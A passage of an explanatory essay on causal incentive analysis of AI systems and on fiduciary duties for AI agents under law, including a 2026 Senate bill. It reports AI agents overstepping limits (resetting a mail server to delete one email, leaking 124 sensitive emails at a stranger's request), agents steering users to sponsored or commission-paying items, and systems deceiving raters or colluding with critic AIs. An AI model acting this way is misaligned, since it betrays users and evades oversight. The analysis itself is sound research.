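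Some remedies help the rater. Under scalable oversight, a second AI points out errors and attempts at manipulation. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, so that the rater can judge the system's plans as well as its behaviour. Both can make deception harder, but the path from behaviour through the rater to the reward remains. Both also add new incentives to deceive, because the system would gain by fooling the second AI or disguising its internal workings. Ward and colleagues also worry that the second AI could collude with the system it is supposed to criticise.

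An impact measure subtracts a penalty for any difference between the user's preferences and what they would have been if the system had done nothing. In the recommender example, the system chooses the neutral post if the penalty for the shift is above 0.1. But the system then has an incentive to hold the user's preferences at that baseline, so it might avoid showing her anything that could give her a new interest.

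A path-specific objective leaves the shift in opinion out of the score, as in the last two columns of the table. The polarising post now scores 0.9 and the neutral post 1.0, so the system chooses the neutral post. It gains nothing by changing the user's opinion or by preventing a change.

It can still change her opinion by accident. If the polarising post earned 0.6 clicks today instead of 0.4, it would score 1.1 and win, and her opinion would shift. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent echo chambers. The method also needs the 0.5 in the polarising row, which is the number of clicks in a world that never happened. Estimating that number requires a model of how posts change opinions. Carroll and colleagues have inferred such a model from recorded interactions, but only in a toy environment.

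A forum reader objected to the post's definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. The reader argued that anything might appeal to somebody's biases, so there is no objective way to say which influence is covert. The reader proposed defining a boundary around each person instead, like the membrane of a bacterium, and counting influence as manipulation if it pierces the membrane rather than entering through its channels. The reply was that covert influence bypasses a person's rational deliberation, and that it is hard to define a membrane that covert information bypasses and other information doesn't, since both come through the same eyes and ears.

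That answers the proposal better than the objection, because "rational deliberation" is no easier to define. The influence diagram doesn't help either, since it represents a good argument and a trick with the same arrow from post to opinion. A path-specific objective avoids the problem by ignoring both kinds of influence. This may suit a news feed, but an app meant to persuade smokers to quit would get no credit for a good argument.

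### Wrong graphs and unexpected learning

If an engineer leaves the arrow from post to opinion out of a causal model, the recommender looks harmless. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Agents*, warn that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that their mistakes can make the safety analysis wrong. They propose a causal definition of an agent that can be tested by experiment. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, explain the idea with the example of Mr Jones watering his lawn. If the grass is replaced with a type that needs less water, a person who cares about the lawn will change his watering rule, while a simple timer will keep to the same schedule. The equivalent experiment on an AI system is to retrain it under changed conditions, which would be expensive for a large model.

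Passive observation is easier than intervention but provides weaker evidence. In a forum discussion, Jonathan Richens of Google DeepMind accepted that two independent coins can look correlated over a finite number of tosses. Richens also pointed out that two programs whose outputs never vary can't be statistically correlated. For the same reason, if a recommender always shows the same kind of post, nobody can learn from its logs how another kind would affect its users.

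The single-agent tests can also miss an incentive when several parts of a system learn together. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a common training design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor maximises the critic's score, and no arrows lead from its action through the outside world to that score, so it has no incentive to control the world according to the test. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world. This error is worse than a false alarm because an engineer who relied on the test would approve a system that needed attention.

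Better tests for complicated cases have come slowly. The group has a complete test for value of information when a single agent makes several decisions and remembers enough between them. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) showed that information can be useful in many graphs where the best existing test was inconclusive, but described this as only a step towards a complete test. Carey, who helped originate the incentive concepts, ended the thesis by discussing how such models both succeed and fail as models of AI safety.

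A trained model may not behave as a causal graph suggests, even if the graph and the test applied to it are right. An incentive describes the best possible policy, but Everitt and colleagues note that computing limits and the choice of learning algorithm also shape behaviour. A 2021 paper by Langlois and Everitt compares two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, which make different causal assumptions. Those assumptions determine how a person's interventions affect what the agent learns, so two systems in the same environment could learn different responses to human control.

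A model can also go wrong when its graph contains no bad incentive. A recommender with a harmless objective might learn to favour angry posts because they scored well during training, and keep favouring them after they stopped scoring well. The missing post was meant to cover this kind of misgeneralisation, so the sequence ends without addressing the problem that incentive analysis is least able to handle.

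People outside the group have been hard to persuade of the approach's value. *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025), a forum post that thanks Richens and Everitt for discussions, begins by complaining that few convincing arguments for such research were in circulation. The group's work on world models may offer a better argument. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to cope robustly with changes in it. *General agents need world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, gave a related proof for agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, and showed how to extract a predictive model from an agent's behaviour.

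If capable agents must contain such causal models, researchers could study the agent's own model of the world instead of relying on an engineer's graph. Ward and colleagues list how to infer that model among the open problems. Knowing that model still wouldn't reveal what the agent is trying to do, because a recommender could use an accurate model of human opinion either to manipulate people or to avoid manipulating them.

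## How would a fiduciary AI be designed, and does agency law fit AI?

An investment adviser who knows that a client panics when prices fall can use that knowledge to calm him or to sell him something. The law often makes such an adviser a fiduciary, with a duty of loyalty, to put the client's interests before her own, and a duty of care, to act with the knowledge and prudence the job demands. Doctors, lawyers, trustees and company directors owe similar duties. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) ask what software has to do when a fiduciary delivers services through AI.

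Legal scholars justify these duties in two ways. The first is that the principal is vulnerable. A patient gives a doctor power over her body and lacks the training to check what he does with it, so she needs more protection than an ordinary customer. The law-and-economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel developed the second justification, which is that contracts are incomplete. Nobody can write down every trade an adviser should make in every possible market. The duties of loyalty and care fill the gaps with the terms the two sides would have agreed to if bargaining took no time or money, and a court can review the adviser's conduct afterwards.

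These justifications have different implications for waivers. A client should be free to give up fiduciary duties for a lower fee if they are only default terms of a contract, but if they exist because he can't protect himself, his agreement to waive them should carry little weight. Benthall and Shekman use both arguments for AI. Most people accept terms of service without reading them, and a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in ways that get uninformed consent.

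They define a fiduciary AI as one that upholds the duties owed by its operator, a person or company. The software itself owes no duties. They take no position on which systems the law should cover. Some operators already have such duties, including data intermediaries, which broker the exchange of personal data between individuals and companies and are regulated under the European Union's Data Governance Act.

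### The six steps

The procedure is a list of questions for anyone designing or auditing a system. It starts with context, because nobody is a fiduciary in every part of life. A financial adviser, for example, owes a client loyalty in handling the client's savings, but not in matters of the client's marriage. Benthall and Shekman use contextual integrity to describe each context.

The second step, identification, establishes who the principals are. This depends on law and social roles, so engineers can't settle it alone. A medical AI might have patients as its principals, while hospital technicians use a separate interface that simply does what they tell it.

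A fiduciary can serve a principal by obeying instructions or by acting on its own judgement of the principal's best interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model because instructions to complex software are as incomplete as contracts, and an interface can steer what people ask for. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

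In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) considers a user who asks an assistant for tips on the best vape. Erickson thinks the assistant could warn about the risks and still answer, but offers no general rule for when it should refuse. A best-interests duty therefore gives the assistant's operator discretion over the user, the kind of power fiduciary law exists to restrain.

The third step, assessment, means finding out what the principals' interests are. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. But many goals can explain the same behaviour. A client who leaves $10,000 in a current account may dislike risk, expect to need the money soon, or never have got round to investing it. If people also act irrationally, we can't in general infer their goals from their behaviour, and people often want a fiduciary because they act badly on their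 own behalf.

Asking people what they want is also unreliable, since their answers change when a question mentions losses instead of gains. Benthall and Shekman recommend combining several sources of information about preferences. They advise against learning people's goals while the system is in use, because it could then manipulate the people it learns from. The law sometimes spares fiduciaries from having to study each person's preferences. Under the prudent investor rule, American trustees follow modern portfolio theory, which balances expected return against risk. But a beneficiary who objects to oil companies on political grounds may still be invested in them.

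The fourth step, aggregation, combines the interests of several principals. Here the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem sets a limit on voting rules that choose one winner from ranked ballots. Every such rule lets one voter dictate the result, allows only two possible outcomes, or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Suppose nine members of a pension scheme vote for a fund, and the fund with the most first choices wins:

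| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Fund A wins with four votes. But if the two members who prefer C pretend to prefer B, then B wins five to four, and they like B better than A.

Benthall and Shekman suggest assessing people's interests in one step and combining them in another, so that nobody can gain by casting a false ballot. The nine members still disagree, and any rule for settling the disagreement involves a moral choice. One option is approval voting, in which each person accepts or rejects every fund, and another is to leave some outcomes unranked. Trustees also have a duty of impartiality, but they may treat beneficiaries unequally as long as self-interest and favouritism play no part. This duty rules out some bad reasons for choosing a fund but doesn't determine which fund to choose.

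### Loyalty and care with $10,000

The last two steps are loyalty and care. Suppose a client has $10,000 to invest for a year. Fund A earns the client $500. Fund B earns the client $400 and pays the adviser's operator a $200 commission.

| Choice | Client gains | Operator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | $500 | $0 |
| Fund B | $400 | $200 |
| Fund B, with the commission passed on | $600 | $0 |

A system that maximises the operator's revenue recommends B. A loyal system recommends A, even though B produces more money in total, because it doesn't count the operator's $200. If the operator passes the commission on to the client, B becomes the loyal choice. With the client's informed consent, the operator could also pass on $150 and keep $50, which would leave both better off than fund A does. In the contract argument, the two sides would reach this sort of bargain.

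A loyal system can still give bad advice if it doesn't know enough. Suppose the $500 from fund A is the average of two equally likely results, a gain of $3,000 and a loss of $2,000, while the $400 from fund B is almost certain. The client needs $9,000 for tuition at the end of the year. A loyal but careless system still recommends A, which gives the client a 50% chance of missing the payment. A careful system finds out about the tuition and recommends B, and loyalty requires it to disclose the commission.

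The revenue-maximising system also recommends B, so an auditor can't tell the two systems apart by this recommendation alone and has to know how each one chose. Lange (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* about a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. The trustee breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict of interest has already tainted her judgement.

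Benthall and Shekman illustrate the duty of care with Zmeta, an imaginary social media company on trial because its service is addictive and harms users. Its lawyers argue that the company acted in good faith because engagement signals what interests users. A court might respond by adopting a "prudent user rule", informed by research on addiction and well-being, under which it is negligent to treat engagement as a measure of users' best interests. Good faith would not be a sufficient defense, since a fiduciary must also be well informed.

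The duty of care also covers the assumptions a system relies on when it has little data. If a hiring system has data on few people like a particular applicant, its decision will depend mostly on its prior. In his argument against Bostrom, Benthall treated the prior as something a system could not intelligently improve. Here he and Shekman hold the designer responsible for it.

### Is a fiduciary AI an aligned AI?

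Benthall and Shekman claim that fiduciary AI is sufficient, but not necessary, for AI alignment. They call their own design procedure "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for legal compliance. These claims are compatible because the first is about a system that upholds its fiduciary duties, and following the procedure may not produce such a system.

The modest claim is sound for now, because courts judge a fiduciary's conduct afterwards and the standard of care changes as people learn more. Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that a law could make the checklist sufficient by creating a safe harbour, a set of conditions that count as compliance.

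The claim about alignment is harder to defend, because the duty of care concerns conduct, while alignment depends on results. Company directors who make an informed decision in good faith aren't liable if it turns out badly. By the same standard, an operator could take every reasonable precaution and still run a system that acts against its users. Benthall and Shekman also define alignment by users' intentions, but a system that overrides an instruction for the user's own good goes against that user's intentions. Their claim holds if both terms mean successfully serving the principal's interests, but then it is true almost by definition.

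In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) show how a system can follow instructions without being loyal. A user asks a shopping agent for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. AI companies mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai want those aims to include loyalty.

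They also want an agent to disclose whom it represents, so that a seller knows who is responsible if a deal goes wrong. None of the six steps directly covers what a system owes to such outsiders. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose 2025 work Lange cites, analyses AI agents in terms of problems that also arise with human agents, including unequal information, authority and divided loyalty.

Benthall and Shekman think fiduciary duties would also limit an AI's power, since a system confined to one role has no reason to collect data or take actions beyond it. In a footnote they allow a possible exception, an AI that serves as a corporate director. It might need general intelligence to run much of the company, but its only duty would be to protect the value of the shareholders' investment. They consider this combination of wide power and a narrow goal particularly risky. The risk would remain even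 if the AI were perfectly loyal, because the company's workers and neighbours aren't its principals and would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### Objections from law and engineering

In a 2019 article, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised proposals to make online platforms fiduciaries for their users. One of their concerns was that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users. Benthall and Shekman reply that directors must serve shareholders within the law, and that a duty to users would be one more legal limit. They add that breaking this duty would hurt shareholders through fines and lost reputation.

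This resolves the conflict in theory, but the appeal to shareholders' interests works only if breaches are expensive. Suppose an operator earns $200 from each client it steers into fund B, and regulators catch one case in 20. The penalty for each case caught would have to exceed $4,000 to make steering unprofitable.

Lange responds to Khan and Pozen by narrowing the proposal to AI assistants that people use over long periods. A company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, and Lange treats this as an undertaking to act for them, regardless of the terms of service. Lange also adds a duty of good faith, which restricts the purposes for which a company may change the assistant, and a duty of candour, which requires the company to tell users about important changes.

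Even in this narrower group, the conflict can be hard to remove. A company that trains an assistant to keep people engaged builds the conflict into the assistant, whereas a human adviser's commission is separate from her advice. Lange would separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's responses. If such measures can't neutralise the conflict, the company would have to stop the conflicted activity. For some companies this would mean giving up their business model, so they would have good reason to fight the proposal.

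Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that today's software can do a fiduciary's job. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email, and agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after an urgent request from someone other than their owner. Liability also can't deter software that has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

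*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, warns that the analogy with human agents can mislead users into assuming that an AI agent owes them loyalty, as a broker would, even when its provider has used the terms of service to narrow its duties.

Much of this is compatible with Benthall and Shekman's proposal, because they place the duty on an operator that does have something to lose. Erickson gives a similar answer to people who object that a mere tool can't owe duties. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a literary agency that uses AI to represent new authors, and concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the agency itself, with full responsibility for what its AI does. The technical failures then become evidence of whether the operator took care, since an operator that knows its system may wipe a mail server shouldn't give it access to one. The warning about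 users is harder to answer, because calling a product "fiduciary AI" could make people trust it more even where the law imposes no duty.

It may also be unclear which company is the operator, since one may train the model, another host it and a third build the shopping app. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep extensive but hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Lee wants to adapt agency law to deal with shadow principals and thinks abandoning that law would be a mistake.

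Lange would give each duty to the company that controls the relevant decision. This is sensible, but a user who gets a bad deal can't see whose decision caused it. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence.

### Research and a Senate bill in 2026

Benthall's institute, the NYU Information Law Institute, has a research programme on these problems. Its *AI and Agency Law* describes three projects. One examines which institutions could set and enforce fiduciary standards for AI, and when in development they should intervene. Another uses computational economics to study systems with several principals. The third is an attempt to describe mathematically why people can't meaningfully consent to a contract with an AI whose tasks they don't understand.

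Benthall helped organise a workshop at NYU on June 4 and 5, 2026, which the GliaNet Alliance co-organised and the Future of Life Foundation sponsored. The programme, *Fiduciary Duties and AI* (NYU School of Law and GliaNet Alliance, 2026), included critics as well as supporters. Lee and William Marks, of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, spoke in a session on whether fiduciary duties are too weak or too strong for AI. Jiaxin Pei, one of Cheong's co-authors, presented technical research, and Dazza Greenwood presented a benchmark for testing whether AI complies with fiduciary duties set by contract. The organisers' open questions included whether today's systems can perform a fiduciary role and how anyone would know when they are ready.

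Later that month, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It would let people appoint an AI agent to shop or manage accounts for them on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. The agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and it may not use personal data for advertising.

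No contract or consent can waive these duties, which fits the argument from vulnerability better than the argument from contract. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), an accompanying summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, calls the duties "fiduciary-like". The act would potentially allow affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, if the agent doesn't put its own interests above the user's. In Riedl and Desai's example, the company might accept a commission on the $425 item, but its agent couldn't choose the $450 one to earn a commission.

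The draft departs from Benthall and Shekman by placing the duties on the agent, which it defines as software. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the provider. Under another clause, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would register providers and must set rules for removing any provider whose agent has violated a duty. It is therefore unclear how much a single disloyal purchase would matter. Certification by an approved body would create a presumption of compliance, which is a weak form of safe harbour because evidence could overturn it.

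The draft also combines obedience with best interests in a way that may favour refusal. If a user tells an agent to put their savings into one volatile stock, the agent risks causing foreseeable harm by complying, and the user can't waive the protection against such harm. Declining doesn't clearly break any of the duties.

Warner introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5051 on July 21, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* noted that several things the earlier draft depended on were not yet in place. Agents would need fiduciary duties that courts recognise, and would have to be able to tell what a particular consumer's interests are.
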